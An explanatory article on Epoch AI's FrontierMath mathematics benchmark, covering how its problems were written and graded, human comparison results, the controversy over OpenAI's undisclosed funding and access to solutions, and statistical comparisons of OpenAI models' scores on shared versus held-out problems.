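# FrontierMath: Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark and the dispute over its OpenAI funding

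## How FrontierMath was built and how hard mathematicians judged it

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems for measuring how well AI systems do mathematics. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, released it in November 2024 with money from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 338 problems, with 295 in the base set (Tiers 1-3) and 43 in a harder extension (Tier 4). Epoch has made twelve of the problems public and bases its reported scores on the rest, the private set.

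A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Researchers compare models by their scores on the same tasks, but the comparison stops being useful once the models all score near full marks. Models have been reaching that point faster and faster. *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) gives the example of GLUE, a 2018 language test that models had mastered a year later. In mathematics, the standard tests were GSM-8K (school word problems) and MATH (contest problems). *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced Epoch's replacement, reported that by November 2024 the top models scored above 90% on both. Public tests also suffer from contamination, which happens when answers end up in training data and a model can reproduce them without working them out. Epoch wanted problems that no model had seen and that were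 hard enough to leave room for scores to rise. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, told Pillay that a system able to solve such a test would be within a couple of years of automating much of science and engineering.

### Writing, checking and grading the problems

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. They included professors, Fields medallists and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school students. Every problem had to be new and have an answer that a program can check, such as an integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. Problems also had to be "guessproof", which Besiroglu and colleagues defined as a less than 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. The answers often run to 30 digits, which makes them harder to guess. A solver could still spot the pattern in small cases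 and extrapolate, so reviewers also looked for shortcuts.

Other mathematicians then checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch also reviewed a random subsample a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A month later, Besiroglu gave Pillay a higher estimate of around 10%, with a target of 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI released fixes for errors in 42% of the problems, far more than either estimate.

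One of the sample problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* shows the kind of question these rules produce. The task is to count the quadruples of 1000 × 1000 complex matrices, A₁ to A₄, in which each matrix squares to the identity, three particular pairs satisfy AᵢAⱼAᵢ⁻¹Aⱼ⁻¹ = AⱼAᵢ, and the other pairs commute. Two quadruples count as the same if a change of basis turns one into the other.

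Each matrix is its own inverse, so the odd-looking relation simplifies to (AᵢAⱼ)³ = I. The key step is to recognise that the equations are then the standard rules for swapping neighbours in a row of five objects. A valid quadruple is therefore a representation, by 1000 × 1000 matrices, of the group of all rearrangements of five objects. Every such representation splits into basic blocks, and this group has seven kinds, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The answer is the number of ways to build 1000 out of those blocks, which is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in 1/[(1−t)²(1−t⁴)²(1−t⁵)²(1−t⁶)]. A computer immediately finds that this is 625,243,878,951. Epoch rates the problem medium-low in difficulty.

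A model under test receives the problem and a tool for running Python code. It can reason and experiment within a budget that is currently a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), but the software forces it to submit at 660,000. It submits a Python function called answer(), which takes no input and must return the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, regardless of the reasoning. Epoch's settings have changed over time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, and the launch tests ran on different code altogether.

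### The tiers, and the first verdicts

Epoch sorted the base set into three tiers. Besiroglu told Pillay in December 2024 that about 25% of the problems were at the level of the IMO, where an "extremely gifted" school student could in theory succeed. He said half needed a graduate education in mathematics, and the last 25% came from the frontier of research, where even the leading experts on a topic might need days to solve one problem. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* lists the February 2025 version as 20% Tier 1, 40% Tier 2 and 40% Tier 3, so scores on the early and later sets are not quite comparable. Epoch called Tier 3 "research level" in 2025, but it now describes the top of Tiers 1-3 as suitable for an advanced graduate student and keeps the word "research" for Tier 4.

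The best-known judgments of difficulty came from two Fields medallists, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, the only way to solve them without a real expert in the area was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and a lot of algebra software. Gowers said they "looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and put them at a different level from IMO problems. Both had reviewed only some of the research-level problems, and Gowers added that these were not really in his area. Their remarks are good evidence about the hardest part of the benchmark, but not about the quarter that Epoch itself had placed at IMO level.

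The first test results were consistent with the mathematicians' view that the problems were hard. Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models, and none scored above 2%. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* lists the scores: Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 2%, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o at 1%, and Grok-2 Beta at zero. The researchers warned that with scores this low, one lucky answer can change the ranking. They also admitted that a few simple simulations were enough to guess the answer to one of the problems the models solved, so that problem did not meet the requirement that answers be guessproof.

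### The human test at MIT

A score of 2% or 20% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score. In 2025 Epoch brought about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts to MIT, split them into eight teams of four or five, and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use AI or ask outsiders. Because no person knows all of modern mathematics, Epoch chose problems that required reasoning more than broad knowledge. Seven were general problems that a good undergraduate could follow, and sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts taking part. Epoch compared the teams with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was then the best on FrontierMath.

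| | On the 23 problems | Reweighted to match the full benchmark | Measured on the full benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average team | 19% | about 30% | no data |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 52% | no data |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% | 19% |

o4-mini's score of 22% means it solved five of the 23 problems. The eight teams each solved between three and six, so o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem. At least one team also solved each problem that o4-mini solved.

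Neither human figure is an obvious baseline. No team had experts in all four advanced fields, which lowered the average. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it favors humans, because it can give them up to eight attempts to the model's one. Epoch AI guessed that a fair human baseline for these 23 problems was 20-30%.

Epoch's headline estimate of 30-50% for the whole benchmark depends on a shaky adjustment. Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set, so Epoch reweighted the results to match the full set's proportions. The same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, nearly double the 19% it actually scored on the full benchmark. o4-mini is the only contestant for which both numbers exist. Epoch suspected that the easier problems at MIT were unusually easy for their tiers. The competition also had only three Tier 2 problems, which the reweighting makes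 worth 40% of the total, so solving one more or one fewer moves a score by 13 points.

If the human figures are inflated by as much as the model's, the range drops to roughly 15-27%. But people would probably have done better with more time. Those who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. It seems safest to use the raw result, that small teams in an afternoon did about as well as o4-mini, and to put little weight on the 30-50% range.

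### Tier 4 and the Berkeley symposium

By then Epoch was collecting harder problems. Many of the research mathematicians it first approached did not find its emails credible or had no interest in the money, according to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025). To speed up collection, Epoch held a symposium in Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025, where Asok, a mathematician, worked with the models. Participants received travel, lodging and a $1,500 stipend. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports a further $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve.

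The criteria carried over from the base set, with one addition. Answers had to be checkable and resistant to guessing, and if a solution needed heavy computation, the author had to supply scripts that ran in under an hour in total on ordinary hardware. Participants split up by field and spent most of the first day testing the models on the problems they had brought. They then reworked the problems that the models solved too easily.

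In its invitation, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, Epoch AI asked for problems "resistant to foreseeable AI" and told the judges to consider which problem would take AI longest to solve when they awarded the prize. It is doubtful that anyone could judge this. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, described a small survey at the meeting in which Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, asked participants to predict which problems the models found hard. Ono said "we're not very good at that". He hoped that models would score zero on Tier 4 for some time but doubted that this would last until 2030. Bartosz Naskręcki, a Polish contributor whose own problem has a 13-page solution, told Research in Poland (2025) that a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find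 an approach to one of these problems. Even so, he expected AI to solve most of them within two to three years.

The two published accounts of the weekend barely seem to describe the same event. Scientific American describes a "clandestine" gathering of thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians, who were bound by a nondisclosure agreement to communicate through the encrypted app Signal and were left stunned by a chatbot. In the article's central scene, Ono posed what experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, "a good Ph.D.-level problem", and watched o4-mini read up on the literature, try a simpler version and give a correct answer in about ten minutes. By the end, the group had found only ten questions that the model could not answer.

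Asok denies that the meeting was secret in any dramatic sense. Epoch had advertised it on social media, and the nondisclosure agreement covered only the problems. Most participants were Californians already interested in AI, a "rather thin cross-section" of the profession. The two accounts are compatible on the facts, since a meeting can be openly advertised and still closed to the public, but they differ on the value of the models' answers. Asok does not discuss Ono's problem, but recalls that stories of "solved" problems spread from group to group and became exaggerated as people repeated them, and that fluent mathematical prose looks right to anyone who does not read it closely. Scientific American quotes a similar warning from another mathematician, Yang-Hui He, who said that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation".

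Asok's version deserves more weight on this point. Asok wrote with input from five other mathematicians, including the symposium judge Ravi Vakil, while the magazine's story relies on Ono, who also consults for Epoch, as the magazine discloses. Neither account includes transcripts that an outsider could check.

### What a correct answer shows

The main objection to FrontierMath's design is that it grades only the final answer, while mathematicians care about proofs.

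Besiroglu and colleagues chose mathematics partly because a program can check the result, without subjective judgment or expensive tests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes the same case for a later benchmark of unsolved problems, which allows testing at scale without people having to read AI-written proofs each time. The IMO coordinator Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in *FrontierMath*, defended the format on principle. He argued that olympiad problems should need insight, little calculation and only elementary knowledge. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two, because an AI system has a computer and broad knowledge of the literature. An algorithm can then stand in for a proof, as it does in programming contests, because a correct number is evidence of the right idea if nobody can compute it without that idea. Chen called this "not a perfect replacement",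 and Epoch AI likewise conceded that solving the problems is not quite the same as constructing original proofs.

A correct number is weak evidence of understanding if solvers can often reach it without the idea behind the problem. Asok reports that when a model got an answer right at Berkeley, its displayed reasoning sometimes showed that it had solved a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer, which would earn a failing grade on an exam. In algebraic geometry, a model could also respond differently when someone restated the same problem in the language of rings, a translation that human specialists make easily. In topology, the models could not draw and manipulate a knot diagram. In combinatorics, they applied standard methods well but stalled on problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even when the prompt gave the right first steps. Many participants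 said that even if a model solved their problems, they would not call it understanding.

One of the public sample problems asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with certain properties and then for its value at 19, which is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179. Nobody would guess that number by chance. But most of Epoch AI's published solution is a proof that only one family of polynomials, the Chebyshev polynomials, can have those properties. A solver who suspects that Chebyshev polynomials are the answer, because they are the famous example, can skip the proof and submit the same number.

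The sharpest criticism came from Matolcsi (2025), a former IMO silver medallist, in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had reported that its model o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath. But in Matolcsi's trials, the model did only about as well as Hungary's best 14-year-olds on Hungarian contest problems, which require proofs, and Matolcsi knew of no recent IMO problem that it could solve. Matolcsi blamed FrontierMath's format. Matolcsi had helped to select problems for contests with numerical answers and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative, because the main idea is usually familiar and the hard part is calculating correctly. OpenAI also reported a score of 28% on Tier 3 alone, barely below the overall score, which is odd if Tier 3 is much harder.

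Replies rebutted part of this argument. In *All of Elliot Glazer's Comments + Replies*, Glazer answered that Epoch's own test of o3-mini gave 11%, and that the public could not get the higher level of performance from the model. Matolcsi had compared OpenAI's score for a stronger set-up with personal experience of a weaker one. Epoch also found that o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on the higher tiers, as one would expect. But other replies made the problem look worse. A contributor to the benchmark wrote that its problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess, and that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had admitted to not fully taking in the requirement that problems be guessproof.

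Even after the exchange, outsiders could not tell what a given score meant, because they could not see which problems a model had solved. Even the public samples had received little scrutiny. The first, on a conjecture of the number theorist Emil Artin, contained a faulty definition that apparently nobody reported for four months, until Matolcsi spotted it in five minutes. The problem's author accepted the correction but thought models had understood the intended question from context. Glazer agreed that secrecy made the results harder for the public to interpret, and was not sure keeping the problems private was worth having to explain them in roundabout ways.

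## What OpenAI paid for, what was kept quiet, and the objections

When Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not tell the public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know either. The details came out over the next eleven weeks, during which Epoch had to correct its account.

### How the funding came out

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot before Epoch approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI. OpenAI supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 advanced problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on LessWrong, says that problem writers were paid roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in writers' fees,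 excluding staff time and reviewing.

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December, so the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. A few hours before the o3 announcement, Epoch posted a fifth version with a new footnote. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes it: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The footnote did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%.

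On 18 January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that Epoch had withheld information from contributors. Contributors had signed nondisclosure agreements covering the problems, and Epoch had told them not to discuss them by email or write them up in online editors. According to The Decoder's account of the post, most contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the answers and was using them to check its models.

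Besiroglu replied and apologized by the following day. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on them. In a Reddit comment reproduced in Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Glazer wrote that OpenAI "has the dataset" and had used it to test o3 in-house. He personally thought the score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. By 24 January Epoch had published its clarification, which included the main contract terms.

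### The terms, and where Epoch's accounts differed

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned all 300 commissioned problems and could read every problem statement and solution, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

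The promise not to train on the problems is not among these terms. The public learned of it from Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong, and Epoch's clarification does not mention it.

Epoch's explanation for its silence also shifted within a week. Besiroglu first wrote that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing" who was paying or that OpenAI had access to the data. The clarification said that the agreement had not stopped Epoch from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. These statements are compatible if Epoch could mention an AI company but not name OpenAI. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming it. The contract therefore explains why contributors did not hear OpenAI's name before 20 December, but not why many heard nothing about industry money or why Epoch waited another month to disclose the ownership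 and access to anyone.

Epoch's first description of the held-out set was wrong. Besiroglu wrote of it in the present tense, calling it "unseen" by OpenAI and saying it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer pointed out on 19 January that the set did not exist yet, according to a timeline by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce. The clarification said that Epoch was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would see the problem statements but not the solutions. In December, Besiroglu had also said that the set had independent funding, but under the terms published in January, OpenAI had commissioned it and would own it.

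This was a serious error, because the held-out set was Epoch's main reason for telling people to trust the scores. When OpenAI announced o3's result, nobody could have checked it on problems whose solutions the company lacked. The confusion persisted in *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, which reports the two organisations as saying that the benchmark is based on a withheld subset meant for unbiased testing. But Epoch's reported scores cover the whole private set, and OpenAI had the solutions to most of it.

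### Whether contributors could consent

Epoch most fully accepted the objection that contributors had agreed to the work without knowing who it was for. TechCrunch reported on 19 January 2025 that Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, had heard from six mathematicians who made significant contributions. They told her that they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark, and most were not sure they would have taken part if they had. The six were a small, non-random group among more than 60 contributors, but their accounts show that the objection was more than hypothetical.

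Some contributors had a particular reason to care who funded the work. People who think rapid AI progress is dangerous may be glad to help the public measure it but refuse to help a leading developer speed it up. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argues that OpenAI may have paid such people, through Epoch, for work they would have turned down if they had known who was funding it. A mathematician might also accept a lower fee from a nonprofit than from OpenAI.

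Lionel Levine, a mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark, was not surprised. He thought it was clear from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. Levine considered the project worse for safety than his other research and drafted an email withdrawing from it, but never sent it. He later decided he had been right to stay, because he had learned a lot from working on something with a direct impact, even if it was unclear whether that impact was good.

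Levine's account helps Epoch's case a little, since it suggests an alert contributor could work out roughly what was going on. But Levine nearly left partly because of a guess about the sponsor, which shows how much the information mattered, and other contributors may not have made the same guess.

Another reply, from a commenter on the LessWrong post, was that Epoch had presented FrontierMath as an advanced mathematics test of the limits of AI, never as a safety project. That is a fair answer to the charge that Epoch broke a promise about safety, but it doesn't address the complaint about consent, because contributors still lacked a fact that some of them would have acted on. Besiroglu acknowledged that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work" and that Epoch should have made openness with them a condition of the deal. Epoch also said that it was contacting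 contributors individually.

### What a developer gains from access

Romer, an economist, objected that OpenAI had an advantage its competitors could not get. Epoch could test the competitors' models, but could not show those companies the problems without OpenAI's written agreement. Romer compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who receives the exam questions early and arranges help with the answers, while the other children first see the questions on exam day. He also argued that a held-out set was a sham if OpenAI could read its questions.

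Epoch's freedom to test any company's models only partly answers this objection. All models are tested on the same problems, and OpenAI cannot stop Epoch from publishing a bad result. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists model evaluations for OpenAI's competitors Google DeepMind and xAI among Epoch's collaborations. The deal therefore doesn't affect comparisons between those two companies' models, but it makes comparisons with OpenAI's models less reliable, since only OpenAI could have prepared for the test.

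OpenAI could benefit from FrontierMath without training on any of its problems. Developers improve models largely by trying many changes to the training method, testing the resulting models, and keeping the changes that raise the score, a process known as hill climbing. A hard test that the company can run at any time makes this easier, because if every version scores 95% on an older test, the company can't tell which change helped. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* did not object to Epoch running a private benchmark on each new release, since the developer would then get one score per model, but worried that OpenAI could run FrontierMath throughout development.

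Hill climbing can also inflate the score. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 290 problems, and each version solves 25% on average. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the best of the 20 would typically score nearly 30%. The real effect would be smaller, because similar models tend to solve the same problems. One round of selection could therefore add a few points to a score, but not nearly enough to raise it from 2% to 25%. It seems more plausible that access would help OpenAI make real progress faster, which the safety-minded contributors did not want to assist.

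*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests that OpenAI could also use FrontierMath's written solutions to check a process reward model, which grades each step of another model's argument and steers that model towards promising lines of reasoning. Checking whether such a grader works on advanced mathematics is hard without difficult problems that have known correct solutions. The post does not claim that OpenAI did this, only that a ban on training would still allow it.

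One commenter doubted that the advantage was large, since OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for testing or hire mathematicians to write new ones, and asked how much time the deal had saved. The post's author replied that problems set aside from training data would not work as well, but agreed that OpenAI could have commissioned its own set without much delay if mathematicians were equally willing to work for it directly. Hong's report suggests that some were not. Still, OpenAI had plenty of money and needed only a few dozen willing people, so the access probably saved it some months at most.

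### A promise that nobody could check

The verbal agreement drew the most suspicion. On LessWrong, one critic told Epoch to get it in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it, and because companies often train on test data without noticing. Others thought a written agreement would still help, because breaking a signed contract carries more legal risk if an employee later reveals the breach.

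bruce asked why Epoch had not insisted on something stronger than a verbal agreement, given that OpenAI would own the problems. Ownership does make the promise weaker. An outside company that borrows a test under licence can lose the licence if it misuses it, whereas OpenAI already had the data and the rights to it. Epoch's remaining leverage was that it could complain in public, and until December it could not even name the company.

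The AI critic Gary Marcus went further and called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", according to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, and whether it had used the problems to generate similar ones for practice. When Meyer published on 21 January, OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it had used its access to train o3.

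Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, responded within days in statements that bruce collected. McAleese denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3 "at all", and said OpenAI had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on any data aimed at the benchmark. McAleese was "extremely confident" of this, explaining that OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

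This statement is a much better answer than the verbal agreement. It covers hill climbing as well as training, and it addresses most of what Marcus asked. It also commits OpenAI to a specific sequence of events that several employees could contradict. The short time between the benchmark's creation and o3's announcement makes it more believable. But OpenAI did not release records that would let an outsider confirm the dates. The statement also covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI kept its access while it developed later models.

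Romer thought this trust was naive. Glazer had written that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results, a view Romer attributed to habits formed in academia, where one exposed lie can end a career. Romer argued that in a winner-take-all market, a lie has to last only until the company has beaten its rivals, because customers then have nowhere else to go. Romer is right that a damaged reputation may hurt a technology company less than a scholar. But the argument depends on a brief lead being enough to eliminate competitors, and it wasn't. In July 2026 Epoch AI was still routinely testing flagship models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's, so OpenAI still had strong rivals and therefore something to lose from a false score.

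Many critics did not object to the funding itself. Two commenters on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* agreed that a safety organisation could take money from an AI company if it was open about it. The post expressed support for Epoch's work and still rated FrontierMath the best test of advanced mathematics. The Decoder similarly argued that the secrecy did not make the benchmark worse, but that the funding of such an important test should have been disclosed from the start.

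This seems the most reasonable view of the funding, because hard problems are expensive to commission and few organisations other than AI companies want to pay for hundreds of them. Disclosing the exclusive access, however, would not have removed OpenAI's advantage. Contributors could have declined to take part and readers could have discounted OpenAI's scores, but OpenAI would still have had the solutions.

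A few people wanted to avoid such deals altogether. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean, Lars Ericson proposed that volunteers build benchmarks without nondisclosure agreements or money. That would solve the problems of consent and unequal access, but it would bring back the contamination that FrontierMath was meant to prevent.

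### What Epoch changed

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access to future contributors before they took part, and to the public. The promise was immediately relevant because OpenAI had already commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4.

Epoch now prints the arrangement next to its results. One benchmark page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, states that OpenAI supports the project, and the current results page says that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark and links to Epoch AI's conflict-of-interest statement. Posts about individual models can be more precise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports tests of GPT-5 Pro and other models, specifies how many problems OpenAI can see and how many of those that GPT-5 Pro solved were in the held-out set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*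 gives the fullest count, for the private problems in version 1:

| Private problems | Number | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1-3, shared | 237 | yes | yes |
| Tiers 1-3, held out | 53 | yes | no |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | yes | yes |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | no | no |

OpenAI thus had the solutions to 78% of the private problems. The terms for Tier 4 were better than the original ones. Epoch held back a larger share of the problems and withheld their statements as well as their solutions, so OpenAI could not hire someone to solve those problems in advance.

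Epoch also publishes a list of its funders and partners, and commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data access agreements. The list gives amounts for most donations, including $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for work with companies. The OpenAI entry lists the development of FrontierMath in 2024/25 and two items for 2026, one of them a "FrontierMath Data Audit". Mathematicians who share Levine's doubts can now also read there that Epoch's staff disagree about whether faster AI progress is good, that the organisation is neutral on the question, and that some of its projects may advance the technology.

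The largest change was in the ownership of Epoch's next mathematics benchmark. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Anyone can read the problems, and since nobody has solved them, there are no solutions for a sponsor to see early. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed answer is correct. It has committed to offering all buyers the same terms and never giving one buyer exclusive access. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution.

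A developer still benefits from a verifier, which it can use to check thousands of attempts, but competitors can now buy the same help. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026.

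## Whether OpenAI's access shows in the scores

Two large gaps between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's led people to suspect that OpenAI had gained from its access. In December 2024 OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. Epoch tested the released version in April 2025 and measured about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%.

Gaps this large are unusual. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' own scores were close to its measurements. But a multiple-choice test leaves less room for tools and long calculations to change the result.

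### What could explain the gaps

OpenAI had also published lower scores. In a reply to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer pointed out that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each included one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's lower December score for o3 matched Epoch's result. OpenAI and Epoch therefore roughly agreed about the models' ordinary performance, and the dispute is about how OpenAI got the higher scores.

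More computation probably explains much of the gap between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said when announcing o3 that the model passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it did far more work on each problem. Glazer, who had the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run, described them as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and backtracking. Epoch's test allowed less computation, since it took place before Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out.

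Other results show that settings alone can move a score by more than ten points. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 on its benchmark of abstract puzzles, the model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini solved 20% of FrontierMath when it had eight tries at each problem, but 32% on the first try when told to use a Python tool.

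OpenAI and Epoch also used different sets of problems. OpenAI used an early set of 180, while Epoch used 290, with a larger share from Tier 3. This probably lowered Epoch's figures, but it cannot explain the whole gap. OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini is about 58 of the 180 problems. If those problems were all in the larger set, 58 correct answers would still give 20% even if the model failed every new problem, but Epoch measured 11%.

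OpenAI tested a prerelease version of o3 in December but released a different one, which it described as "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. ARC Prize, an outside tester, could not score the released model at high effort because most attempts failed or timed out.

Contamination is a poor explanation for a gap between two tests of the same model, because a model that had learned the answers in training would score well whether Epoch or OpenAI tested it. But Epoch never tested the December version of o3, and a contributor to the benchmark thought that o3-mini's 32% probably came from an internal version too. The gaps therefore don't rule out contamination in the models that OpenAI tested.

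OpenAI's score for o3-mini on Tier 3 was barely below its overall score, and this detail does look suspicious. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, since the answer to a hard problem is no harder to recall than the answer to an easy one. Longer reasoning could produce it too, if the extra time helped most on hard problems.

### Comparing shared and held-out problems

A better test is to split the results of a single run by whether OpenAI has the solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should score higher on these problems than on equally hard ones whose solutions Epoch withheld. Both scores come from the same model, scaffold and token budget, so none of the explanations above can account for a difference.

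Nobody could run this test on o3 when OpenAI announced the model, because the held-out set did not exist until 2025. Epoch's set has 53 problems from Tiers 1-3, whose statements OpenAI can read, and 20 from Tier 4, whose statements it did not receive.

Romer argued that withholding only the solutions was no safeguard. A test problem is useful only if somebody can solve it, and if Epoch can find mathematicians to do that, OpenAI can too. OpenAI could also pay the original writers for their solutions. Writers reportedly received $300 to $1,000 per problem. At that rate, 53 solutions would cost at most $53,000, and OpenAI could afford several times that.

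Romer is right that the Tiers 1-3 arrangement would not stop a company determined to cheat. It can still help detect a company that, carelessly or deliberately, trains on the files it has without commissioning new solutions. More subtly, OpenAI could use the problem statements to write similar practice problems. This could raise scores on both shared and held-out problems, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

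The Tier 4 arrangement addresses most of this, since nobody can commission a solution to a problem they have not read. OpenAI could still try to buy problems from their writers, but a mathematician would have to break a confidentiality agreement to sell one. The larger weakness is the testing, because Epoch has to send the problems to computers it does not control. It ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. But Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of GPT-5.2 Pro that staff ran by hand on OpenAI's ChatGPT website. After such a test, the Tier 4 problem statements stay secret only if OpenAI does not keep or study what Epoch sent.

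Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. He was wrong, since Epoch tested the released o3 and published an unflattering score, although it never got to test the December version.

### What the comparisons found

The table gives Epoch AI's published results for three OpenAI models. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the shared and held-out problems were equally hard and OpenAI's access had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05.

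| Model | Problems | Solved, shared | Solved, held out | Probability by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1-3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |

In Tiers 1-3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. That is the direction contamination would produce, but with only 53 held-out problems, luck could easily produce it too. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

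√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)] ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. A difference has to reach about twice that, or 15 points, to be significant. Because luck can also shrink a real difference, the true effect would have to be about 21 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

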